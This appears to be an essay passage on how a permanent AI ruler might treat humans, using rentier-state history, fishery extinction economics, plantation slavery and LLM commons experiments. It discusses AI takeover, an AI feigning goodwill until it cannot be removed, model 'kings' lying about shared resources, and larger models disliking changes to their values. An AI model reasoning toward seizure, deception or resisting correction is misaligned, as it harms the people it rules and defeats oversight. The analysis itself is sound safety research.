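In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on what happens when AI can replace most workers, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that human rulers might lose interest in people before any AI took power. They think states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A state that lives on taxes from work gains by paying for schools, roads and courts. If it could live on income from AI, it would get no return on that spending.

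A preference for human workers can keep people employed only if someone has both the money and a reason to pay them. Drago and Laine use teaching to make this point against the common argument that some jobs will survive because customers prefer a human. Parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but a state that no longer gains from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages can't pay for them either.

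*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a state can raise by taxing work. If work earns a fraction L of national income, and ε measures how strongly taxes shrink taxable income, the limit is L/(1 + εL) of national income. When ε is 1, the limit is 37.5 percent if work earns 60 percent of income, about 9 percent if it earns 10 percent, and about 1 percent if it earns 1 percent.

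A smaller share can still be a larger amount. In an economy a hundred times as large, 1 percent would be more than 37.5 percent of today's economy. A state might therefore still gain from funding schools after work had become a tiny part of the economy. It would lose this reason to fund them only if schooling stopped paying for itself, or if the money would earn more elsewhere.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even harsh governments have served people tolerably well partly because they need people's work and cooperation at every level, not only their taxes. Officials interpret the rules, and most citizens obey without anyone forcing them. A government can't harm the population its soldiers come from too badly, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. As AI takes over this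 work, the government depends less on people. Each office and army may adopt AI simply because it works better, so this can happen without any AI system rebelling.

Both works are about institutions that people run. Human rulers need clean air, edible food and doctors, so they have to keep at least some of the systems that supply these, but an AI ruler would need none of them. Human rulers who wanted to do without their soldiers and officials would also have to replace them first, and those people could resist while they still had their posts. An AI ruler that had already filled those posts with copies of itself would no longer face that resistance.

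People might benefit if a permanent AI ruler had no rivals. Drago and Laine worry that competition will stop states from being generous, because a country that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind its rivals. A ruler without rivals would not face this pressure and could support people at no risk to itself, though it would still need a reason to do so.

The remedies also depend on who rules. In a comment on *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on the same danger, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that American democracy survives mainly because labour earns about 60 percent of national income. He thinks voters could still tax the owners of AI after labour had lost its economic value, if they controlled the army through good enough checks and balances. This is a serious objection to the intelligence curse in a working democracy. But people under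 an AI ruler could not vote it out and would have no army to enforce a tax on it.

### Why Oman built schools

Oil states give some idea of how rulers behave when they don't depend on their subjects' work. They are examples of rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource. Some researchers expect the rulers of such states to buy public support with generous welfare, while others expect them to keep the money and neglect everyone else.

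*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) gives an example of each, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since that decade.

| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Regional average, 2010 |
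|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

After oil was discovered in Oman in the mid-1960s, the government at first spent little of the oil money on its people. Sultan Said's 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He thought schooling led to rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

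A rebellion began anyway in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and within a few years the rebels wanted to overthrow the whole regime. In 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. Oil paid for this and for a larger army at the same time.

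Eibl and Hertog conclude from a study of countries around the world that oil money lets a ruler provide welfare, and a threat to his power gives him the motive. In oil-rich states where a movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in similar oil states without such a threat. Separatist movements had no consistent effect, perhaps because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own state. Threats in countries without much oil did not lead to consistent gains either.

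The effect Eibl and Hertog found appeared only for left-wing movements, which tend to demand redistribution, and their results for primary schools were mixed. Poor public services may also help cause rebellions, although the statistical method accounts for some of this. They did not test whether rulers with oil who face no threat do less for people than rulers without oil. Other studies disagree about the average effect of oil on health and education.

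If Eibl and Hertog are right about Oman, its people gained because they could endanger the regime. The subjects of an AI ruler that could not be removed would pose no such danger. Drago and Laine add that AI could spot most plots early, and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. They also warn that a ruler who gives in to a threat can withdraw the concessions later. Oman's history counts against this last point, since the state had defeated the rebels by 1976 and still kept its public services. But Eibl and Hertog think welfare lasts partly because cutting it could give opponents a cause to rally around, and a ruler whose opponents were harmless would not have that reason to keep it.

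Norway shares its oil income in another way, through a fund that Drago and Laine put at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, so voters could insist on a share of money they had not earned by working. For people under an AI ruler to do the same, the ruler would have to inherit such institutions and choose to obey them, and it would then hardly have final power.

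Oil states may also be too mild a comparison. An oil well takes up little land, so Equatorial Guinea's government could enrich itself and ignore most villages. An AI that wanted ever more electricity and minerals would eventually want the land under the villages too. People who failed the upkeep test could then lose their homes and food, which is worse than the poverty that neglect would cause.

### Other things people could supply

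People might be useful to an AI ruler in ways that tax revenue doesn't measure. By late 2026, AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so office work seems unlikely to protect people for long. Manual work may protect them for longer. Drago and Laine expect limits in robotics to slow the automation of the physical economy, and an AI that took power before robots could replace miners, electricians and chip-factory technicians would need them to keep its computers running.

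This need could last for years or even decades, but the ruler would have a strong reason to end it. It could use human workers to build the robots that replaced them. Until then it would maintain the roads and hospitals that kept workers productive, but it might stop making longer-term investments well before the robots were ready. If a school would take 15 years to begin raising tax revenue, and the AI expected to replace its pupils in ten, the AI would expect no return from the school, however patient it was. Kulveit and colleagues expect human firms and workers to stop investing in skills for the same reason.

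An AI ruler might also need information from people. *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests that an AI might need a constant supply of human judgements to keep its behaviour in line with human values. That would give people work only under an AI that was trying to follow their values. A ruler with other goals might still want to know things such as how a local mine floods or what a community will tolerate. People could supply this information for as long as the AI's sensors and records had gaps, but once it had recorded a fact, it would no longer need the person who told it. Studying human behaviour would take a sample of people, not billions.

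People who accept a ruler as legitimate obey without much coercion, so the ruler can spend less on guards and tax collectors. An AI might provide courts and clinics to win that acceptance. But the ruler only has these expenses if it has people to govern, so the saving could lead it to treat useful subjects better without giving it a reason to keep useless ones. The approval of useless subjects would matter more if outside governments or rival AIs might intervene on their behalf, but a permanent ruler would probably have removed that danger.

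People might remain useful longest as insurance against machine failure. Copies of one AI system could all share the same flaw, and a solar storm could damage electronics over a wide area. People would survive either and might be able to restart the machines. If each year brought a one in 1,000 chance of a failure that only people could repair, and the AI would lose a million units without that repair, keeping people would be worth up to 1,000 units a year.

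To guard against a flaw that disabled its machines, the AI would look for something that took fewer resources than keeping people to repair them. It could store shielded spare parts, or keep backup machines of a different design that would not share the flaw. If it still wanted people, it would need perhaps a few thousand trained technicians and the communities that supported them, far fewer than the billions now alive. The technicians would also need tools and a working knowledge of the AI's systems, which would help them sabotage it. If the AI failed so badly that only they could restart it, they could decide to leave it switched off.

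## When a patient owner uses up what it owns

An AI ruler that needs what people produce and expects to rule them forever could still gain most by ruining them, if it could invest what it seized at a high enough return. Economists worked out why by studying fish and whales, which are renewable stocks that replace what hunters take unless the hunters take too much.

Overfishing is common where nobody owns the fish, because a crew that leaves a fish in the sea leaves it for the next boat. Every crew therefore takes all it can, as thieves do in a country without a ruler. A single secure owner would have an encompassing interest in the stock, because it alone would benefit from any fish it left to breed. But Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that even this owner might do best to wipe the stock out. The best-known example of such a stock is the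 blue whale, which breeds slowly.

### Why money can outgrow whales

Suppose one company owns every blue whale in a sea that can support 100,000. Hunting costs nothing, and a whale always sells for the same price. When there are only a few whales, their number grows by about 5 percent a year. Growth slows as the sea fills up, so N whales increase each year by

0.05 · N · (1 − N/100,000).

The company can catch this many every year without shrinking the population.

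Now suppose it kills one extra whale, sells it for a price p and invests the money at a yearly return of r. It gains r · p a year for ever. But it also has to cut its yearly catch by the growth that whale would have added, which is

0.05 · (1 − N/50,000).

*The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks* (Clark, Clarke and Munro, 1979) calls this kind of return the stock's "own rate of interest". The lost catch is worth p times this rate, so p drops out of the comparison. The company keeps killing whales as long as r is higher than the whales' own rate.

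| Return on other investments | Whales the company keeps | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 1,250 |
| 2% | 30,000 | 1,050 |
| 4% | 10,000 | 450 |
| 5% or more | 0 | 0 |

The whale population never grows faster than 5 percent a year, so a company that can earn a higher return elsewhere kills all the whales. If it starts with 50,000 whales worth $10,000 each, catching 1,250 a year indefinitely brings in $12.5 million a year. Killing every whale brings in $500 million, which earns $50 million a year at a 10 percent return.

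The company doesn't have to be impatient to do this. It might care as much about its income in a hundred years as about its income today, and it would still be richer in a hundred years without the whales.

The science writer Jeremy Cherfas reported on meetings of the International Whaling Commission and could not understand why whalers had nearly destroyed the animals they lived on. Clark's papers gave him an answer, that "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea". But no company ever owned the blue whales, and competing fleets hunted them, so their decline doesn't show what a sole owner would have done.

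Clark's conclusion also assumes that whales' value won't rise enough as they get rarer to make up for their slow growth. Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, explain that an owner should add the growth in a stock's price to the growth in its size. If whales multiplied by 5 percent a year and their price rose by 4 percent, keeping them would return about 9 percent a year.

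### What can save the last whales

In the example, the last whale is as cheap to catch as the first. Sinn's *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (1982) shows that extinction is never profitable if the cost of catching the last animals rises without limit. Suppose instead that a ship catches one whale a day for every 1,000 in the sea, and a day's hunting costs $50,000. When 5,000 whales are left, the ship catches five a day, which only just covers its costs. The company stops there, however much it could earn elsewhere.

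Sinn points out two exceptions. Animals that gather in shoals, like the Peruvian anchovy, may stay easy to catch down to the last one. A species may also have a minimum viable population, below which it dies out. If that minimum were 8,000 for blue whales, they would die out even if a company stopped hunting them at 5,000.

Economists had studied this second exception for stocks that nobody owned. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that a sole owner may also choose extinction when a stock is only slightly above its minimum, and so recovers very slowly, even if the return on other investments is low.

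Suppose the remaining animals would sell for 20 today, while a recovered stock would provide 10 a year forever. At a return of 3 percent, that income is worth 102 today if it starts in 40 years, so the owner waits. If it starts in 100 years, it is worth only 17, so the owner kills the animals now.

Cropper also found that a large stock can be safe at a high rate of return, because the benefit of each extra animal falls as the owner harvests more at once. Lars Olson (not Mancur) and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, reach a similar conclusion for cases where a larger stock makes each harvest more profitable. In one of their examples, an extra unit of stock never grows by more than 37 percent in a period, but an owner with a discount rate of 45 percent still preserves the stock if it starts large enough.

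An owner that has already paid for its equipment will run a stock down further than one that still has to buy it. Clark and his co-authors show that a company with ships it can't resell counts only the cost of running them. Cherfas says that Japan went on whaling for this reason after buying other countries' old fleets cheaply.

People under an AI ruler would probably be more like anchovies than scattered whales, because most live in towns and their property is easy to find. Robbing the last of them might not cost much more than robbing the first. A ruler that already had drones and police would count only the cost of using them when deciding whom to rob. It might leave remote mountain villages alone because they had too little to justify the trip.

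Cropper's result is more worrying for a population that war has left poor. If the population needed a century to become productive again, even a fairly patient ruler might gain more by taking what it had left.

### What an AI ruler could earn elsewhere

Clark's reasoning applies to the AI in Thompson's model. In the earlier example, where S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, seizing everything brings in an extra 70 now but loses 25 in every later year.

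If the AI invests the extra 70 at a return of r, it earns 70r a year. Seizing pays if this is more than 25, so r has to be above 25/70, or about 36 percent. In Thompson's notation, the AI seizes when

r > (T − s)/(S − T).

At a return of 20 percent, the extra 70 earns 14 a year, so the AI gains more by taxing. At 50 percent, it earns 35 a year, so the AI gains more by seizing. Even a patient paperclip-making AI would have reason to seize resources if they could build more paperclip factories than later taxes would.

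Few investments today earn near 36 percent a year for long. But an economy of machines that built more machines might grow much faster than today's. At 36 percent a year, the AI's investment would double in a little over two years.

The boom wouldn't have to last. Suppose the AI could double its investments every year for five years and then earn only 3 percent a year for ever. By the end of the boom, the extra 70 from seizing would have grown to 2,240. If the AI had taxed people instead and invested the extra 25 each year, it would have 775, plus a continuing advantage of 25 a year, worth about 833 at a return of 3 percent. That comes to about 1,608, so seizing would still leave it better off. A ruler that lives for ever might therefore rob people at the start of its reign to gain from a few years of rapid growth.

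Taxes might grow too. If the 25 that the AI gives up each year by seizing rose by 10 percent a year, the AI would gain from seizing only if the return exceeded about 46 percent. People are safer if the boom makes their work more valuable, or if the AI can't turn what they own into machines. It could reuse power stations and computer chips, but it would have little use for people's clothes.

High returns can also protect people when getting rid of them is expensive. Tisdell (2009), in *Notes on Biodiversity Conservation, The Rate of Interest and Discounting*, argues that converting a habitat often costs a lot at first and pays off only later. A higher interest rate makes such projects less attractive, so he thinks it will usually help wild species.

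Replacing people with machines could be a project of this kind. In the earlier example, the AI replaced people only if its discount factor was above about 0.96, which corresponds to a return on other investments below about 4 percent. With these invented numbers, the AI robs people when the return is above 36 percent, so they are safe from both dangers only between 4 and 36 percent. In practice, better machines would probably raise the gain from replacing people as well as the return on other investments, so fast growth might not protect people much from replacement.

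### Sugar planters and the price of a captive

Slave owners made similar calculations about human beings. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, more enslaved people died than were born, and planters bought captives from Africa to replace the dead. John Newton, a former slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist, described the reasoning in *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade* (1788).

A planter in Antigua told Newton that owners had compared two ways of running an estate. They could feed enslaved people well and work them moderately, so that they lived to old age, or work them to exhaustion and buy others. The owners concluded that working people to death was much cheaper. The planter said that on several estates, enslaved people seldom lived more than nine years.

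Newton was repeating one man's account more than 30 years later, but the population figures are consistent with it. Ships landed an estimated 2.3 million Africans in the British Caribbean, according to the SlaveVoyages database. Traders sold some of them on to other colonies. Even so, the historian Barry Higman puts the enslaved population of the British Caribbean in 1834 at only about 665,000.

The return on money could affect an owner's choice between raising children and buying adults. Suppose raising a child cost 5 a year for 12 years, and a captive adult cost 80. Without interest, raising the child would cost 60, less than the price of an adult. But if the owner could invest that money at 10 percent instead, it would grow to 107 by the end of the 12 years, so buying would be cheaper. If captives became scarce and their price rose to 150, raising children would be cheaper again.

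Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, so planters could no longer replace the dead with new captives from Africa. J. R. Ward's *British West Indian Slavery, 1750–1834* (1988) describes how planters improved food and medical care and encouraged births. They had begun doing so before the ban, as captives became more expensive.

These changes did not stop the decline everywhere. Jamaica's enslaved population fell from about 346,000 in 1817 to 311,000 in 1834, partly because many of the Africans brought there as adults were growing old. In Barbados, where most enslaved people had been born on the island, the population rose from about 77,000 to 83,000. The loss of replacements gave owners a reason to keep enslaved people alive, but owners still treated them brutally.

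An AI ruler with no outside supply of workers would be in roughly the position of a planter after the 1807 ban on importing slaves. If it could build machines to do the same work, it could replace its workers, as planters could before the ban, and the price of replacements would probably fall over time.

### Language models that share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI systems preserve a renewable stock when doing so benefits them. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model share a lake and catch fish from it. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. If the lake starts full, the five can therefore catch 10 tons each every month without reducing the stock. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

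Most of the 15 models tested nearly always emptied the lake, or used up the shared resource in two similar scenarios, within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs. Adding a greedy newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents that had already learned to cooperate reduced this to 33 percent. Agents that could communicate overused the resource less.

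Later experiments let the agents change the rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents proposed and voted on rules for their fishery. When fish were plentiful, this increased by 22.5 percentage points the share of runs in which the whole group survived, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed everyone.

A shared lake is more like a country with many roving bandits than one with a stationary bandit, so even a patient agent may have reason to fish heavily.

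*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closer to testing a ruler. Four agents share a pool worth $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. In one version, all four are equal. In another, three "peasants" can each take up to $30, and then a "king" can take any amount of what is left. Each agent earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of the value that remains in the pool.

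Suppose the peasants take $45 in total. If the king takes the other $75, it earns 25 and the pool collapses. If it takes only $15, the pool refills, and the king earns 20 in each of 12 rounds, or 240 altogether. A king that cared only about its own earnings should therefore take the smaller amount.

Most kings didn't preserve the pool. Across 11 models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 73 percent lower with a king than among equals, and 87 percent lower when the king could also lie to the peasants about the pool's size. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run among equals and in none with a king, but GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash preserved it in every run with an honest king.

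The failures don't seem to come from bad arithmetic. In a separate test, six of the models chose a sustainable strategy over an immediate grab at least 92 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini always picked a sustainable amount when Borah asked it directly, but as king it took 96 percent of what the peasants left, and the pool collapsed after one round. Developers have since released stronger models, which may be better at acting on what they can work out.

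Some kings behaved much as Mancur Olson would expect. In runs where the pool survived to the end, kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, when they had no future income to protect.

But Borah's king is not a sole owner, because the peasants can also drain the pool. It has nowhere to invest what it takes, while the pool can double every round, so under Clark's rule the king has no reason to empty the pool before the end. A test of Clark's rule would have to pay the king interest on what it takes and raise the rate until the money grew faster than the pool.

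## How the argument changes with what the ruler values

Olson's ruler protects people because he wants the revenue they bring in. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that every dictator is like this. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, he argues that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising their personal power "or perhaps something even more idiosyncratic". Both held their territory for decades and kept other thieves out, yet millions of their subjects starved. Cowen adds that a ruler with so much at stake may resist liberal reforms because he fears that richer and freer subjects would overthrow him.

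Olson counted armies and prestige among the things an autocrat buys with his revenue, so a ruler who wants power still needs productive subjects. This argument is stronger for power over other countries, which requires paying for an army, than for power over the subjects themselves. Farmers produce more when they can decide what to plant, so a ruler who controls them more closely gives up some output. Stalin's collective farms are hard to classify as a pursuit of power or of revenue, because they gave him more control over the peasants and also made it easier to take their grain.

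### Tinpots and totalitarians

The economist Ronald Wintrobe built the desire for power into his models of dictatorship. *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990) compares two types of dictator who stay in office through repression and loyalty. A tinpot wants palaces and foreign bank accounts, so he acquires only as much power as he needs to keep his job, while a totalitarian wants as much power as he can get.

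When the economy does well, people become more loyal, and the tinpot and the totalitarian respond in opposite ways. The tinpot can stay in office with fewer police, so he cuts repression and spends the savings on himself. The totalitarian uses the extra loyalty to increase his control over the population. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), Wintrobe treats these two as extremes and assumes a dictator can want both consumption and power, within the limits of the money he can raise.

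A made-up example shows how the budget limits a dictator's power. People produce less as control tightens, while the police cost more.

| How closely the ruler controls people | Tax revenue | Cost of control | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Fairly closely | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| Very closely | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Completely | 6 | 20 | −14 |

A tinpot would control people loosely and keep 23. A totalitarian would control them very closely, leaving them some freedom only because their taxes pay for his police.

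An AI ruler could escape this limit and pay for complete control if its machines earned 14 a year elsewhere, or if better surveillance cut the cost of that control from 20 to 6.

Wintrobe's dictators want things that people commonly want. An AI ruler's goals might be stranger, and different AI systems could value the same secure territory quite differently.

### A ruler that wants what people make

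The AI in Thompson's model, which wants zinc, has an encompassing interest in people's output as long as they supply part of what it uses. It protects people to the extent that they add to that output. If a clinic can spend 30 to cure a worker who will later pay 50 in tax, the AI gains from the cure. It gains nothing directly from curing a retired worker. It might still pay for retired workers' care to keep younger workers content, but it would stop if younger workers became content without that care.

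Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, ran into this problem when he proposed running a state as a profit-making corporation. He imagined a king of California who notices that millions of his subjects cost more than they bring in. Killing them would raise the state's market value, often by a million dollars a person. Yarvin called this the "dire problem" and suggested several solutions, which the blogger Scott Alexander examined in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (Slate Star Codex, 2013).

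Yarvin first answers that the king would govern by law and would have promised to protect his subjects before he took office. Alexander replies that a government can change the law, and that a king who rules without anyone's consent doesn't need to win it with promises. Yarvin also suggests that the king could create jobs for unskilled people by paving roads with brick instead of asphalt. Alexander doubts that a ruler who cared only about profit would damage his own economy to give people dignity.

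As a last resort, Yarvin would put people who can't support themselves into sealed pods and give them rich virtual lives. Alexander thinks a pod would probably cost more than a prison place, which he puts at about $50,000 a year. It would be cheaper to pay each person $40,000 to live in a pleasant town. But killing them would be cheaper still, so each of Yarvin's remedies needs a king who wants something besides profit. Alexander wrote in 2014 that he no longer endorsed everything in the FAQ, though the weaknesses he identified were in other parts.

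Alexander also doubts that a state's owners would keep caring about profit. Very rich people often find other things more interesting than money, as Bill Gates did with malaria. An AI might not change like this, because a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible is never fully met.

Some goals would make people harder to replace. If a ruler wanted songs composed by humans, no machine could supply them. The ruler would have an interest in composers for as long as it wanted the songs, but it would have no direct reason to protect anyone else. It could also keep the composers in barracks if they wrote just as well there.

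### A ruler that wants control

A ruler that wants control for its own sake has an encompassing interest in obedience. If it enjoys giving orders, it needs living people to carry them out, so it has a reason to feed them and keep them from killing each other. If it wants nothing to happen without its permission, even obedient people are a problem, because they might do something unexpected. Either way, it has no reason to make people richer or better educated unless it needs their taxes or skills.

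Rulers who plan to stay have sometimes destroyed a large part of their own tax base to secure control. After the murder of a local earl, William the Conqueror's forces killed about 100,000 people in northern England in 1069 and 1070, which Alexander estimates was 5 percent of the country's population. William may have thought that terror in the north would keep the rest of England paying taxes, in which case he wanted control for the sake of revenue. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish that motive from a desire for control itself.

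Yarvin believed that a secure ruler would not need terror. He admitted that twentieth-century dictatorships were horrifying, as Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* notes. But he argued that Hitler and Stalin terrorised people because they depended on public opinion, whereas Elizabeth I kept her throne because of who she was, and a rival could remove her only by killing her.

Alexander answers that this made security more important to Elizabeth without giving her more of it. Her half-sister had imprisoned her in the Tower of London, and as queen she kept a secret police. Only about 30 of 84 Roman emperors died of even remotely natural causes.

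Alexander's reply is convincing about kings, but an AI that no one could remove would have the security that Elizabeth lacked. If it had repressed people only to stay in power, it could stop. An AI that valued control for its own sake would have no such reason to stop, and would no longer have to worry that harsh treatment might cause a revolt.

### A ruler with no use for people

An AI that wants paperclips and can make them without human help has an encompassing interest in its territory, but not in the people who live there. It would stop a war that threatened its power stations and repair a dam that supplied them with water. People living below the dam would benefit too, but only because they also happened to need it repaired. If the AI's machines could tolerate dirty air, it would have no reason to keep the air clean.

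People would be in danger if the AI wanted their land, and they might be in danger even if it didn't, because they could sabotage its machines or build a rival AI. Suppose that guarding against them takes 3 units of output a year and removing them would take 50 units once. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, guarding them for ever is equivalent to giving up 30 units now, so it guards them. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is equivalent to giving up 300, so the AI removes them. Patience makes the AI more dangerous to people here, as it does when the AI can replace them with machines. Confiscating people's computers and workshops might take fewer resources than either option, and would leave them alive but poor.

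### A ruler that wants approval or conformity

An AI might also want something from people other than their work, such as their approval or their conformity to a single way of life. It would then have an encompassing interest in what people believe or how they behave. This interest could remain even if the AI no longer needed their work, because praise from a machine would not satisfy a ruler that wanted human approval.

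But a ruler can win people's approval without improving their welfare. Suppose better clinics would raise a ruler's approval from 60 to 80 percent at a cost of 40 a year, while propaganda would do the same for 5. A ruler that wanted only approval would choose the propaganda and might also close the newspapers. To be safe from this, people would need a ruler that wanted the approval of well-informed people who were free to withhold it, which is a much more demanding goal.

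Small differences in the goal could also have large effects. If 700 out of 1,000 people approve of the ruler, a ruler that cared about its approval rate would gain from killing the other 300, because the rate would rise from 70 to 100 percent. A ruler that cared about the number of admirers would still have 700, so it would gain nothing from the killing. It would want the population to grow, even if each new admirer had barely enough to eat.

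A ruler can also value conformity more than revenue. The Albigensian Crusade, a thirteenth-century war against heretics in what is now southern France, may have killed up to a million people when France had about twelve million, according to Alexander. That estimate is high, and the crown gained territory from the war, so the crusade is not a pure case of a ruler giving up income for faith. Still, a bandit who wanted only taxes would not have cared about his subjects' religious beliefs.

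Under an AI with this kind of goal, people who conformed might be safe for as long as it ruled. But if they or their descendants changed their minds, the AI would treat the change as a fault to correct.

### A ruler that cares about people

A ruler that cares about people has an encompassing interest in their welfare itself. Even moderate concern could change its behaviour a great deal. Let w be the value it puts on a unit of income in people's hands, compared with a unit in its own. Olson's autocrat has a w of 0, while a ruler with a w of 1 doesn't mind who has the money. When national income rises by 1, the ruler collects t in tax and people keep the rest, so the increase is worth

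t + w(1 − t)

to the ruler. This is the same as w + (1 − w)t, which is the share that McGuire and Olson give a ruling group that earns a fraction w of market income. A ruler that cares about people therefore behaves as if it earned part of their income. In the made-up economy, a w of a quarter is enough to bring the tax rate down from 50 to 33 percent, and a ruler with a w of a third or more keeps nothing for itself.

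This assumes that the ruler has no other income. If its machines also earned money and w were above a third, the ruler would spend some of that money on people's roads and clinics.

A ruler's concern for people, unlike its need for workers, would last after better machines were invented. The concern might not have to be strong. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to keep the tiny share of sunlight that reaches Earth for itself, but one that valued human lives even slightly might be willing to give up that share. Slight concern would protect people less earlier on, when they still occupied much of the land the ruler could use.

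A caring ruler could still do great harm. It might forbid people to climb mountains or choose their own work, for their own good. It might care much more about some people than about others. And if it measured welfare by asking people whether they were happy, it would have the same reason as a ruler that wanted approval to manipulate their answers.

### Why good conduct proves little

While people are productive, a ruler that needs them and a ruler that cares about them do many of the same things, such as keeping order, building roads and treating sick workers. The caring ruler would tax less, but its subjects would find it hard to tell from the tax rate which kind of ruler they had unless they knew which rate would raise the most revenue. The clearest difference would appear only when people stopped being useful.

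Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that their AI ruler cares about them, a 60 percent chance that it merely needs them, and a 30 percent chance that it will rob them within a year. If the year passes without a robbery, they can rule out the robber, and the chance that the ruler cares about them rises to 10 in 70, or about 14 percent. As long as people stayed productive, another thousand years of peace and good roads would leave it at 14 percent, because both remaining kinds of ruler would provide both.

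People could learn more from how the ruler treated those who produced nothing. Suppose a caring ruler would have a 95 percent chance of looking after people too old to work, while one that needed workers would have a 20 percent chance of doing so, to please the workers' families. If the ruler looked after the old, the chance that it cared would rise from 14 to 44 percent.

Schools offer another test, because a ruler that wants only output would stop funding them well before robots took over the work. If a ruler kept opening schools while building the robots, that would be better evidence of goodwill than building roads.

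An AI that didn't care about people could still pass these tests if it knew that people were deciding whether to trust it with power. Paying pensions for a few years would cost it little compared with what it would gain from ruling permanently. Once nobody could remove it, it would have less to gain from pretending, though it might still want people to trust it enough to invest. Its behaviour would then be better evidence of its values, but people could no longer use that evidence to decide whether it should rule.

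### What present models seem to value

It would be better to find out what an AI values before it has power. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to do this with 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then made the models choose which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders.

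From these choices they estimated two numbers for each outcome: μ, the average value the model puts on it, and σ, which measures how much that value seems to vary from one answer to the next. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If μ is 1 higher for x than for y and both values of σ are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

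Mazeika and colleagues found that a set of values predicted a model's answers more accurately as models got larger. If the answers were arbitrary, no set of values would predict them well. The largest models contradicted themselves, by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1 percent of the sets of three outcomes checked. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, these models named their most valued option more than 60 percent of the time.

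Some of the results bear on what kind of ruler such a model would be. Larger models generally disliked outcomes that would give them power through physical force, although a few capable models did not. Models of all sizes moderately liked gaining power without force.

Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. The researchers described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed. The stronger the present preference, the more the larger models tended to dislike its reversal. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. But a ruler with the same attitude would have a reason to keep its original goals for as long as it ruled, whether they were good or bad for people.

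The models did not value all people equally. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. The same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

The ten-to-one figure is less solid than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the value a model puts on N lives in a country is

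a · ln(N) + b,

where a measures how much the number of lives matters to it, and b varies with the country. If a is the same for two countries and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e raised to the power d/a. With d at 0.23, the model trades 1.26 lives for one if a is 1, but ten lives for one if a is 0.1. A lopsided exchange rate can therefore mean that a model cares a lot about nationality, or that it barely responds to the number of lives.

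The method also relies on models' choices between written descriptions, which may not match what they would do with real power. Some of their other choices are less orderly than these, as the tests of models' patience showed.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' values became more alike as the models grew, even across model families. They suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text. If so, a rival AI might differ little from the one people wanted to leave, which would weaken Thompson's hope that they might escape to a more benevolent one nearby.

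Developers may be able to change a model's values before it has any power. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations it was not trained on. To rely on this, developers would have to know that the new values would still guide the model once it was much more powerful.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considers most of today's language models pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what a typical human would want, he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future systems.

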